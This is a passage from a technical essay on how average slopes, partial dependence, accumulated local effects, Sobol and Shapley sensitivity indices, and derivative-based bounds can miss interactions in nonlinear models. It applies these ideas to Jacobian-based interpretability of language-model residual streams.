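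The mistake was widespread. Ai and Norton found 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none interpreted the interaction coefficient correctly. Mize later examined 53 *American Sociological Review* articles on nonlinear interactions, and 50 of them relied on the coefficient alone.

*Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* (Norton, Wang and Ai, 2004) illustrates the consequences with survey data on whether 12,365 American adults visited a doctor's office in 2000. The coefficient on the interaction between sex and lack of insurance was statistically insignificant. But the interaction effects calculated for each person ranged from −5.8 to +8.3 percentage points and averaged −0.9. Someone who saw only the coefficient or only the average would have thought there was little to explain.

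In *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, Greene (2010) argued that statistical tests of interaction effects are not necessarily informative, and suggested ways to examine the effects without testing. Simonsohn agrees that the average is of little use, since the average of +11 and −8 is 1.5, which describes neither case. The problem is even clearer in the population with indices of −3 and +3. If two variables each have a coefficient of 1 and the model has no product term, their interaction effect is about +0.041 in one half of the population and −0.041 in the other, so the average is exactly zero.

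Simonsohn also asks whether researchers should want the full interaction effect. He separates conceptual interactions, in which the variables influence each other's effects, from mechanical ones, which arise because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose a school texts parents when a student misses homework. The texts may do little for the grades of students already certain to get an A, even if those students become more involved in class. The full effect, which includes this ceiling, is right for predicting grades, but the coefficient is better for studying involvement.

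Puhani (2008), in *The Treatment Effect, the Cross Difference, and the Interaction Term*, points out that Ai and Norton's point does not apply to difference-in-differences, a common research design that compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. In a nonlinear model, the difference between these two changes, called the cross difference, would not be zero even without treatment. The treatment effect is therefore the observed cross difference minus the one expected without treatment, and it has the same sign as the coefficient on the product term.

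In 2018 the editors of the *American Sociological Review* declared "the case is closed" against using a product term's coefficient to judge interactions in models like logistic regression. *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities*, a teaching page by a co-author of a widely distributed statistics package, disagrees. In its model of about 563,000 traffic stops in San Francisco, which included a product term for race and sex, being Black raised the probability of a vehicle search by 6 percentage points more for men than for women. Without the product term, the difference was still 4.8 points. A logistic model without a product term always shows an interaction in probabilities if two groups start from different probabilities, so finding one adds little information.

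The two camps mostly disagree about which output to measure. *Is the Effect Larger in Group A or B?* (Bloome and Ang, 2022) shows that this choice can even change which group has the larger effect. The same choice arises in language models, which compute a score for each token and then convert the scores into probabilities. A direction in the residual stream that adds the same amount to a token's score in every context will change the token's probability most where that probability is near one half. The Jacobian lens differentiates only as far as the last residual stream, so the conversion to probabilities can't create interactions in its matrices. A researcher who wants to know how often the model will produce a word has to include the conversion.

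### Curves in place of a single number

Machine-learning researchers have developed several ways to show what the AME leaves out. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve plots the prediction for one observation as the input of interest varies over its range and the other inputs stay fixed. Averaging the curves for all observations gives the partial dependence curve, an older and very popular summary.

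For the gate $y = g \cdot x$ from earlier, each ICE curve is a straight line with a slope of +1 or −1. The partial dependence curve has their average slope, 0.8, which matches none of them. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar problem in a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of the day affects predicted rentals differently on working days and days off, and the average curve hides the difference.

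ICE curves show such differences but not their cause, and they become hard to read when several inputs interact. They also require a separate plot for each input, which is impractical for a residual stream with thousands of coordinates.

Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal in the data and follow a standard normal distribution, and the model is

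$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

The squared term is zero on every real observation, so the output is just $x_1$. But partial dependence pairs each value of $x_1$ with every value of $x_2$ and averages the outputs, which gives $x_1 + x_1^2 + 1$. Raising $x_1$ from −2 to −1 lowers the output by 2 according to this curve, but raises it by 1 on the real data.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid evaluating the model so far from the data. The method divides the range of an input into short intervals. For each observation in an interval, it moves that input from the lower edge to the upper edge, keeps the other inputs fixed, and records the change in prediction. It averages these changes within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right. With ever shorter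 intervals the result approaches

$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \int_{x_{\min}}^{x} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\,\middle|\,x_j = z\right] dz$$

In the example, the ALE curve is a line with the correct slope of 1. Its average slope over the population equals the AME, and the curve also shows how the effect varies along the input. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) uses ALE to obtain marginal effects from neural networks and tree-based models of financial volatility.

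ALE still averages within each interval, so a gate with even odds produces a flat line. It also needs a lot of data, because each interval uses only part of the sample. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) found that sample size strongly affects the error of both partial dependence and ALE, especially ALE.

Short intervals do not entirely remove the problem of correlated inputs either. Suppose again that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, but the model is $f = x_1 + 5(x_1 - x_2)$. Every observed output is $x_1$, yet the derivatives are 6 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$. The AME and ALE both give these values, even though the inputs always rise together in the data, and raising both by one unit raises the output by 1. An economist using the model to learn about the world should distrust the 6, because a model with 50 in place of 5 would fit the data equally well.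 For someone studying the network itself, the 6 correctly describes its response to a change in $x_1$ alone, but that change never occurs in its ordinary inputs.

*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) reports that when inputs are highly correlated, importance measures that vary one input independently of the rest often give drastically different rankings from measures that account for the correlation.

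### Steps in place of derivatives

Scholbeck and colleagues would abandon derivatives altogether. Their forward marginal effect is the change in prediction for a step of a chosen size $s$:

$$\mathrm{fME} = f(x_j + s,\, x_{-j}) - f(x)$$

Here $x_{-j}$ stands for the other inputs, held fixed. The result is exact for that step, whatever the shape of the function. It also works for decision trees, where the derivative is zero almost everywhere because predictions are constant except at jumps. The step can change several inputs at once, which lets a researcher follow a known correlation between them.

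The forward effect describes only the two ends of the step. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure, which compares the function along the way with the straight line joining the two ends:

$$\mathrm{NLM} = 1 - \frac{\int_0^1 (f - \text{line})^2\,dt}{\int_0^1 (f - \bar f)^2\,dt}$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average prediction along the step. A value of 1 means the function is straight, and a value below 0 means the line fits worse than a constant.

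A step can score near 1 even when the derivative at its starting point predicts the change poorly. A step from −3 to +3 on the logistic curve raises the probability by 0.91 and scores about 0.96, because the curve stays fairly close to the straight line between the two endpoints. The derivative at −3 predicts a rise of only 0.27.

Larger steps are more likely to leave the region covered by the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on $y = x^2$ plus noise for $x$ between −5 and 5. One-unit steps from points above 4 ended outside that range and gave irregular effects. They recommend shortening such steps, or discarding observations that are already outside the data. When inputs are correlated, a step can leave the data even if each value is ordinary on its own, and researchers disagree about how to detect this.

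For large networks, steps also take more computation than derivatives, because each new direction or step size requires another run of the model, while one backward pass computes the derivatives with respect to every input.

### Splitting the inputs until the effects agree

An average describes individuals better when their effects are similar. Scholbeck and colleagues calculate the forward effect for every observation, then use a decision tree to divide the observations into regions with similar effects. In a model of Boston house prices, adding one room per dwelling raised the predicted median price by \$5,430 on average, with a standard deviation of 68% of that figure. In one of the four regions, where homes had fewer rooms and few residents were what the dataset calls "lower status", the average was \$6,790, with a standard deviation of 31% of that figure.

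Herbinger and colleagues extend this idea to whole curves with a method called GADGET. It repeatedly splits the data on the other inputs, each time choosing the split that most reduces the variation in individual effects within the parts. It works with partial dependence, ALE and a third method based on Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. An earlier method, REPID, handled only partial dependence and found separate regions for each input of interest, while GADGET can find regions that suit several inputs at once.

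For the gate, a single split on $g$ produces two regions with slopes of exactly +1 and −1. A single split works less well for other interactions. If the slope of $x$ equals another input $z$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, splitting at zero gives two regions with average slopes of −0.5 and +0.5, but the slopes within each region still span half the original range. If the slope is the product of two independent gates, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, splitting on either gate alone does not reduce the variation at all, so a method that chooses one split at a time may stop before finding the pattern.

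When inputs are correlated, regions based on partial dependence rely on unrealistic combinations of them, so ALE is safer. The tree may also split on an irrelevant input that closely tracks the real gate. The resulting regions would still predict effects well on similar data, but would fail if the correlation broke down.

Recent work broadens the use of regions. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a general framework that explains each region using only that region as the reference population, to reduce disagreement between explanation methods. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures how far individual effects typically deviate from their region's average after splitting, in the units of the output.

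All these methods need a list of inputs to split on. For a language model, the gate could be a phrase such as "today is opposite day" at the start of the prompt. Splitting on coordinates of the current residual stream will find this gate only if those coordinates contain some information about the phrase. Otherwise a researcher has to think of the phrase and add it to the list.

### A small change applied to everyone

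Although Scholbeck and colleagues argue against summarizing a nonlinear function with a single average marginal effect (AME), the AME correctly gives the average effect of a small change applied to everyone. Like the mean Jacobian, it always passes the average-effect test. In the population with indices of −3 and +3, raising every index by 0.1 increases the average probability by about 0.0045, as the AME predicts, while the marginal effect at the mean (MEM) predicts an increase of 0.025.

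Many policies come close to this. A government that changes a tax slightly, or a health agency that adds a little of a nutrient to flour, can't choose a different dose for each person. Policies that can be targeted require more information. In the drug example, treating every patient raises the recovery rate by 0.4 points, but treating only those who benefit raises it by 5.2 points.

Some questions about networks also concern the average effect of a small change. An engineer may want to make a model slightly more polite by adding the same small vector to the residual stream in every prompt. The mean Jacobian gives the resulting change in the average final state, for prompts like those used to compute it. It also gives the average effect of a hardware change that shifts an activation by a small constant amount everywhere. A readout from the Jacobian lens shows which words a small increase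 along a given direction would favour, on average, across ordinary text.

Asking what the network is doing on one particular prompt is a different kind of question, and so is asking whether a direction ever has the opposite effect. Ablation looks more like a change applied to everyone, but it removes a different amount in each context. Removing a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the activation $h$ by $-(v \cdot h)\,v$, and the average first-order effect is

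$$-\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot h)\,J_f(h)\,v] = -\mathbb{E}[v\cdot h]\;\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]\,v \;-\; \mathrm{Cov}\big(v\cdot h,\; J_f(h)\,v\big)$$

The mean Jacobian gives only the product of average slope and average strength, leaving out the covariance between them. Suppose a concept has strength 10 in 1% of contexts and is absent from the rest, and the output responds to it with slope 1 where it is present and slope 0 elsewhere. Its average strength is 0.1 and its average slope is 0.01, so the predicted average drop in output from ablating it is 0.001. The actual average drop is 0.1, which is a hundred times as large.

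## How much of a function's behaviour does its average slope miss?

An average slope near zero can mean that an input does nothing or that its effects cancel. The standard way to tell these cases apart in large engineering simulations, such as those of floods or aquifers, is to split the output's variance into shares for each input and each combination of inputs. For normally distributed inputs, a short chain of inequalities connects these shares to the average slope.

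### Splitting the variance

Let $f$ depend on independent inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and let $f_0$ be its mean. The main effect of $x_i$ is the amount by which the average output departs from $f_0$ once we know $x_i$:

$$f_i(x_i) = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_0$$

The interaction $f_{ij}$ of two inputs is what remains of $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i, x_j]$ after we subtract the mean and both main effects. Doing the same for triples and larger groups gives a sum that reproduces $f$ exactly:

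$$f = f_0 + \sum_i f_i + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij} + \dots + f_{12\dots d}$$

Every term after $f_0$ averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. This makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of $f$.

Ilya Sobol expressed these variances as shares of the total. The first-order Sobol index, $S_i = \mathrm{Var}(f_i)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$, is the share due to $x_i$ alone. The total index $T_i$ adds the shares of all interactions that include $x_i$. *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) interprets $S_i$ as the expected fall in variance if we fix $x_i$, and $T_i - S_i$ as the share due to its interactions. $T_i$ is also the share of variance that remains, on average, if we fix every input except $x_i$.

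Take $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, where both inputs are standard normal. If we know only $x_1$, the average output is $x_1$, because $x_2$ averages to zero. If we know only $x_2$, the average output is 0. So $f$ splits into a main effect $x_1$ and an interaction $x_1x_2$, each with variance 1. This gives $S_1 = 1/2$, $S_2 = 0$, $T_1 = 1$ and $T_2 = 1/2$. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction.

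### Estimating the shares by swapping columns

Calculating $S_i$ directly would take $M$ runs of the function for each of $M$ values of $x_i$. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) describes a common shortcut that needs only $M(d+2)$ runs for all the inputs together. We draw two independent tables, $A$ and $B$, each with $M$ rows and one column per input. For each input $i$ we also make a hybrid table $A^{(i)}$, which is $A$ with column $i$ taken from $B$. Then we run the function on every row of every table.

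A row of $A$ and the matching row of $A^{(i)}$ differ only in $x_i$. Half the mean squared difference between their outputs therefore estimates the variance that $x_i$ causes when the other inputs are fixed:

$$T_i \approx \frac{1}{2M\,\mathrm{Var}(f)} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(f(A_m) - f(A_m^{(i)})\big)^2$$

A row of $B$ and the matching row of $A^{(i)}$ share only $x_i$, so the covariance of their outputs estimates $\mathrm{Var}(f_i)$ and gives $S_i$. In the example, replacing $x_2$ with a new value $x_2'$ changes the output by $x_1(x_2 - x_2')$, whose mean square is 2. Half of that, divided by the output variance (also 2), gives $T_2 = 1/2$, as before.

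According to *Sampling from Gaussian Processes* (2025), $M$ can be a few thousand. For a residual stream with 4,000 coordinates, even $M = 1{,}000$ requires four million runs of the later layers.

"Given-data" estimators avoid these extra runs by reusing existing inputs and outputs. They sort the runs into bins by the value of one input and compare the average output across bins. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) applied this approach to all 10,696 weights of a small neural network and classed 209 of them as relevant. The ten largest indices added up to 0.52. But comparing bin averages measures main effects only, so an input like $x_2$ would score zero.

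### Slopes that cannot cancel

The Morris method takes fewer runs. At a random point, we raise one input by a fixed step $\Delta$, usually a sizeable part of its range, and divide the change in output by $\Delta$ to get an elementary effect. Doing this for all $d$ inputs at $R$ random points takes $R(d+1)$ runs. Each step changes only one input, but the starting points cover the whole input space.

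Morris summarized each input by the mean and standard deviation of its elementary effects. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, explain that a high mean indicates an important overall influence, while a high standard deviation indicates an interaction or nonlinear effect. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the mean, so Campolongo and colleagues later added the mean of the effects' absolute values.

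In the example, the elementary effect of $x_2$ is $x_1$ for any step size. Its mean is 0, so someone who looked only at the mean would discard $x_2$, but its mean absolute value is 0.80 and its standard deviation is 1. The effect of $x_1$ is $1 + x_2$, which has a mean of 1, a mean absolute value of 1.17 and a standard deviation of 1.

The standard deviation can't distinguish curvature in an input from interactions between that input and others. Large steps also miss fine detail. For the rippled line from earlier, $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, every elementary effect with a step of 1 is within 0.02 of 1.

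Derivative-based sensitivity measures shrink the step to zero. The most useful one, according to Kucherenko and Iooss, averages the squared derivative:

$$\nu_i = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2\right]$$

For $f = x_1 + x_1x_2$, $\nu_1 = 2$ and $\nu_2 = 1$. A backward pass, which gives the derivatives of one output with respect to every input, takes at most four to six times as much computation as running the function. For a network with thousands of activations, this is far less computation than swapping columns takes.

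### Four quantities in order

For independent standard normal inputs, the average slope, the two Sobol indices and the average squared slope always satisfy

$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\partial f/\partial x_i]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} \;\le\; S_i \;\le\; T_i \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The numerator on the left is the square of an entry of the mean Jacobian.

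The left-hand inequality follows from Stein's lemma, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\partial f/\partial x_i] = \mathbb{E}[x_i f]$. Only the main effect $f_i$ contributes to this average, because every other term of the decomposition is uncorrelated with $x_i$. The mean derivative is therefore $\mathbb{E}[x_i f_i(x_i)]$, the slope of the least-squares line through the main effect. Since $x_i$ has variance 1, the line's variance is its slope squared, and a least-squares line never has more variance than the curve it fits. Dividing both variances by $\mathrm{Var}(f)$ gives the inequality.

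Kucherenko and Song (2016), in *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, stated this result as a lower bound on $T_i$. Roustant, Gamboa and Iooss (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Generalized Chaos Expansions. Lower Bounds for Sobol indices*, pointed out that the bound applies to $S_i$, so it is a rough guide to $T_i$.

The middle inequality holds because $T_i$ is $S_i$ plus other shares, none of them negative.

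The right-hand inequality comes from the Poincaré inequality, which limits how much a function can vary if its slopes are small. For a standard normal $x$ and a smooth function $g$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(g(x)) \le \mathbb{E}[g'(x)^2]$$

We can see why by writing $g$ as a constant plus uncorrelated polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, called Hermite polynomials. A component with degree $k$ and variance $v$ contributes $kv$, which is at least $v$, to the mean squared derivative, so the variance of $g$ is at most its mean squared derivative. We can then fix every input except $x_i$, apply this inequality to the resulting function of $x_i$, and average over the fixed inputs. The variance averages to $T_i\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$ and the mean squared derivative averages to $\nu_i$.

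Sobol and Kucherenko proved this last inequality for normal inputs and, with a different constant, for uniform ones. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* (Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues, 2012) extended it to a wide class of continuous distributions, each with its own constant. If a normal input has variance $\sigma_i^2$ instead of 1, both outer terms in the chain gain a factor of $\sigma_i^2$.

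In the example, the four terms are 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 1 for $x_1$, and 0, 0, 1/2 and 1/2 for $x_2$. The average slope in $x_2$ is zero, even though $x_2$ is involved in half the variance.

### What each gap means

| Function and input | Squared mean slope / variance | $S_i$ | $T_i$ | Mean squared slope / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_1x_2$, input $x_1$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_1 + x_1x_2$, input $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
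| $x^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $x^3$ | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Gate $g \cdot x$ at 90/10, input $x$ | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 51 |

If the squared mean slope differs from $S_i$, the main effect is nonlinear. For $x^2$, the positive slopes on one side of zero cancel the negative slopes on the other, so the average slope accounts for none of the variance.

A gap between $S_i$ and $T_i$ means that input $i$ interacts with other inputs. In the gate example, the gap is 0.36. The gate's total index is also 0.36, although its entry in the mean Jacobian is zero.

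A gap between $T_i$ and the mean squared slope means the function curves in $x_i$ even when the other inputs are fixed. The ripple in the last row barely affects the output, but it makes the slopes very large.

The right-hand gap can be very wide. Lamboni and colleagues tested a standard function with 20 inputs, using the constant for each input's distribution. One exponentially distributed input had a total index of 0.165 and an upper bound of 7.98, which is useless because the index is a share and can't exceed 1. The bounds also ranked some inputs differently from the total indices. An input with a total index of 0.055 had a bound of 1.53, while one with a total index of 0.192 had a bound of 0.23. The bounds worked better for ruling inputs out, as several inputs that hardly mattered had bounds of 0.014 or less.

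Roustant and colleagues narrowed the other end of the chain by adding average second derivatives. For standard normal inputs, their bound is

$$T_i \ge \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}\left[\left(\mathbb{E}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 + \sum_{j \ne i}\left(\mathbb{E}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

In the example, the second derivative with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 1 everywhere, so the bound for $x_2$ is 1/2, which equals its total index. But second derivatives can also average to zero. For $f = x_1(x_2^2 - 1)$, the mean slope with respect to $x_1$ and the mean second derivative are both zero, even though all of the variance involves $x_1$.

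The choice of output also affects the size of the gaps. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) found that the first-order and total indices of a simple flood model were almost equal when the output was the height of the overflow, so the model was effectively linear. Roustant and colleagues studied the cost of flood damage, which involves thresholds, and found rather large interactions between four of the eight inputs. Converting a language model's scores into probabilities causes a similar change.

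### A ratio that measures consistency

Dividing the left end of the chain by the right end removes the variance of $f$:

$$R_i = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\partial f/\partial x_i]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2\big]} = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the derivative. The ratio is 1 if the derivative is the same at every input and 0 if its positive and negative values cancel completely. It is 0.5 for $x_1$ in the example, 0.64 for the 90/10 gate, and 0.0016 for the drug that helps 52% of patients and harms 48% by the same amount.

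For independent normal inputs, the chain also implies that $R_i \le S_i/T_i$. If $R_i = 0.95$, interactions therefore make up at most 5% of the variance that involves $x_i$. $R_i$ can also be low without interactions. For the cubic, which has only one input, it is 1/3.

The same idea works for a direction $v$ in the residual stream, where the response $J_f(h)\,v$ is a vector:

$$R(v) = \frac{\big\|\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]\,v\big\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|J_f(h)\,v\|^2\big]}$$

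A researcher who is already computing Jacobians for the mean can also record the squared length of each response with little extra computation. This ratio can be computed without assuming how the activations are distributed, but it bounds interactions only when the inputs are independent and normal.

A few large derivatives can dominate the ratio. If the slope is 1 in 99% of contexts and 30 in the rest, the ratio is only 0.17, even though the slope is the same in nearly all contexts. Small samples inflate the ratio. If the true average slope is zero, an estimate from ten prompts will be around 0.1 instead of 0. The ratio also describes only very small changes, so it is about 0.02 for the rippled line even though that function is nearly straight.

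### Correlated inputs and Shapley effects

Outside the normal distribution, the left end of the chain can fail. If $x$ is uniform with variance 1, the mean slope of $x^3$ is 3 and the variance of the output is 3.86. The left-hand term is then 2.33, but a share of the output variance cannot exceed 1. The right end has problems with heavy tails. Roustant and colleagues note that the Cauchy distribution, for example, has no Poincaré constant. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) derives bounds that multiply the squared derivative by a weight depending on $x_i$, which helps with some heavy-tailed distributions.

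Correlation is a more basic problem, because the decomposition assumes independent inputs. In the earlier example, the function ignores an input that has a correlation of 0.8 with one it uses. If we write the function as $f = x_1$ and call the ignored input $x_2$, then $S_2 = 0.64$, because $x_2$ predicts 64% of the variance, but $T_2 = 0$. The total index is smaller than the first-order index it is supposed to include. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains that when inputs are dependent, the decomposition is not unique and we can no longer interpret a Sobol index as the percentage of variance that an input explains. The coordinates of a residual stream are correlated, so indices for individual coordinates have this problem.

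Shapley effects are one response. They borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $c(A)$ be the share of variance we can explain by knowing the inputs in a set $A$. We reveal the inputs one at a time in a random order and credit each with the increase in $c$ when it appears. The Shapley effect of an input is its average credit over all $d!$ orders:

$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[c(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - c(P_i^\pi)\big], \qquad c(A) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_A])}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

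where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of inputs that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$.

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that when inputs are independent, each input receives its first-order index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. For $x_1 + x_1x_2$, this gives 3/4 to $x_1$ and 1/4 to $x_2$.

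In the correlated example, $x_2$ gets a credit of 0.64 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley effect is 0.32. This is reasonable for someone deciding which quantities to measure, since $x_2$ helps predict the output. But it is misleading for someone who wants to know what a network uses, because the function doesn't depend on $x_2$. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* acknowledges the underlying limitation that Shapley effects can't separate interaction from dependence.

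Shapley effects are also hard to compute. An exact calculation needs the explained variance for all $2^d$ subsets of the $d$ inputs. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) samples random orderings of the inputs instead and needs $(d+1)N$ runs for $N$ samples. If the inputs are dependent, it must also draw some of them from their distribution given the others, which is a serious obstacle for a residual stream because nobody can write down its density.

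An alternative is to report two sets of indices. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares Shapley effects with an approach that calculates "full" indices, which include what an input shares with the others, and "independent" indices, which exclude it. In the example, the full index for $x_2$ is 0.64 and the independent index is 0. Reporting both shows that $x_2$ predicts the output only through its correlation with $x_1$.

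### Rare events and missing signs

An input's share of the variance can also be the wrong measure of its importance. Suppose $f = x_1 + 3e$, where $x_1$ is standard normal and $e$ is independent of $x_1$, equal to 1 in one case per thousand and 0 otherwise. Then $e$ accounts for only 0.9% of the variance. If outputs above 5 are dangerous, ranking the inputs by their share of the variance would put $e$ last, even though $e = 1$ in about 99% of dangerous cases.

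Reliability engineers avoid this by redefining the output as 1 when the system fails and 0 when it doesn't, then computing sensitivity indices for this new output. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* does this with Shapley effects. It is difficult to get enough failures to analyse. In the example, only about one random input in 43,000 gives an output above 5. Harmful outputs from a language model may be similarly rare on ordinary text, so a variance share or average slope computed from ordinary text might not reflect what causes them.

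*Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that Sobol indices rank inputs well but don't show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. The average slope does give a direction, so it is worth reporting alongside the indices, preferably with the consistency ratio.

### Variance shares in neural networks

Researchers can avoid correlated inputs by choosing the inputs themselves. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), Fel and colleagues masked regions of an image at random and estimated each region's total index from the classifier's outputs alone. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes how to extend this method from image regions to concepts inside the network. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) computes indices for single neurons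 while altering images in several ways at once. Researchers can make the random changes independent, but the altered images may be unlike those the network normally receives.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, applied a similar index to parts of language models. In one experiment, they gave factual prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" to GPT-2 small. They replaced the vector that one block adds to the residual stream at the last token with the one it adds on another prompt, and measured how much this changed the gap between the scores for the right answer and a wrong one. Half the mean squared change, divided by the variance of the gap, has the same form as the estimate of $T_i$ from swapped columns.

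Swaps ranked the first MLP, the part of the first layer that processes each position alone, first out of 24 blocks. A gradient-based method ranked it 13th. This doesn't prove that using slopes caused the low ranking, because zeroing the block's output, which involves no derivatives, also ranked it only ninth. The swap ranking was still useful for choosing which blocks to keep. When Guo and colleagues kept only its top two blocks and zeroed the other 22, the model retained 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.4% when they chose the two blocks by zeroing.

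The index isn't a true Sobol index, because the blocks depend on each other and the replacement comes from a prompt with a similar score gap. Guo and colleagues derive a bound on the resulting error. Matching prompts more closely reduces one part of it, but not the part due to dependence between blocks. The researchers discard any estimate above 1 as invalid, but an estimate below 1 can also be wrong.

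Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of interactions that a language model needs in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*. In one prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is as long as the time between May 13 and another date, and the model has to answer "July". They varied the three months independently, giving 1,728 combinations for each wording, and decomposed the residual stream at the last token into main effects and interactions.

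Knowing any one or two of the months leaves all twelve answers equally likely. Any part of the residual stream that depends only on the answer must therefore be in the three-way interaction. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, this interaction became organized by the answer around layers 17 and 18. Before that, the model relied on the interaction between the first two months, which encodes the time between them. Removing that interaction around layers 15 to 17 sharply reduced accuracy.

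From about layer 18 onward, Arora and colleagues could discard everything at the last token except the average activation and the three-way interaction, and the model did better than the unmodified version, which had the right month among its top three predictions 85.4% of the time. This removed all the main effects without hurting performance, so they were unnecessary at that position.

The other two pairs of months also had orderly interactions, but removing them made little difference. So even if an interaction explains some of the variance in an activation, that isn't evidence that the model uses the interaction.

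These are interactions between words in the prompt, not between coordinates of the residual stream. Once the answer is in the residual stream, the remaining layers could be close to linear. A fixed matrix fails earlier, when the stream holds only a sum of separate contributions from each month, because multiplying that sum by any matrix gives another such sum, with no three-way interaction. The full decomposition is limited to small problems, since a fourth month would require 20,736 combinations.

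Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, handle hundreds of inputs by looking only for the strongest interactions. They randomly masked words in a prompt, recorded the model's output, and fitted decision trees to the results. With more data, fits that included interactions kept improving after purely additive fits had stopped. They also switched attention heads on and off in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered history questions. Interactions between heads, especially heads in the same layer, explained much more of the variation in accuracy in the deeper layers than in the earlier ones.

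Butler and colleagues also found that, in samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, strong interactions usually came with strong effects from smaller groups of the same inputs. When inputs $i$ and $j$ interacted strongly, for example, each usually had a strong effect of its own. This result is more encouraging for simple summaries, because it suggests that inputs like $x_2$, which matter only through an interaction, may be uncommon in such tasks. But these effects were calculated separately for each example, so a word could still have a positive effect in one and a negative effect in another, and the two would cancel in an average.

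## Where has linearization misled other sciences?

Engineers, economists, neuroscientists and weather forecasters have relied on linear summaries that turned out to be wrong or incomplete. The engineers and economists tried too few combinations of inputs. The neuroscientists averaged effects that cancelled out, and the forecasters applied a derivative to changes too large for it to approximate well. A network's Jacobian can fail in each of these ways.

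### One input at a time

Modellers often use one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs matter in a computer model. They set every input to its best estimate, move one up or down, record the change in output, and put it back before moving the next. A partial derivative at the best estimate is the same procedure with a tiny step, so the Jacobian at the average input is an example of it.

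Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offered a geometric argument against the practice. Scale every input so that its range has length 1. The possible combinations of $k$ inputs then fill a cube with $k$ dimensions, and the best estimate is at its centre. Moving one input by at most ½ never takes us outside the ball that just touches the cube's faces. That ball's share of the cube is

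$$\frac{\pi^{k/2}}{2^k\,\Gamma(k/2+1)}$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions.

| Number of inputs | Share of the cube inside the ball |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 79% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.0000025% |

American Scientist's *An Adventure in the Nth Dimension* explains that the ball misses the corners of the cube. At each corner every input is extreme at once, and the number of corners doubles with each new input. One-at-a-time runs cover even less than the ball, because they lie only on the lines through its centre, one for each input.

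The method fails when inputs interact. The volumes aren't the reason, because any finite number of runs covers zero volume, including runs at random points. If the output is a sum of separate curves, one for each input, then runs that vary one input at a time are enough to recover it in any number of dimensions.

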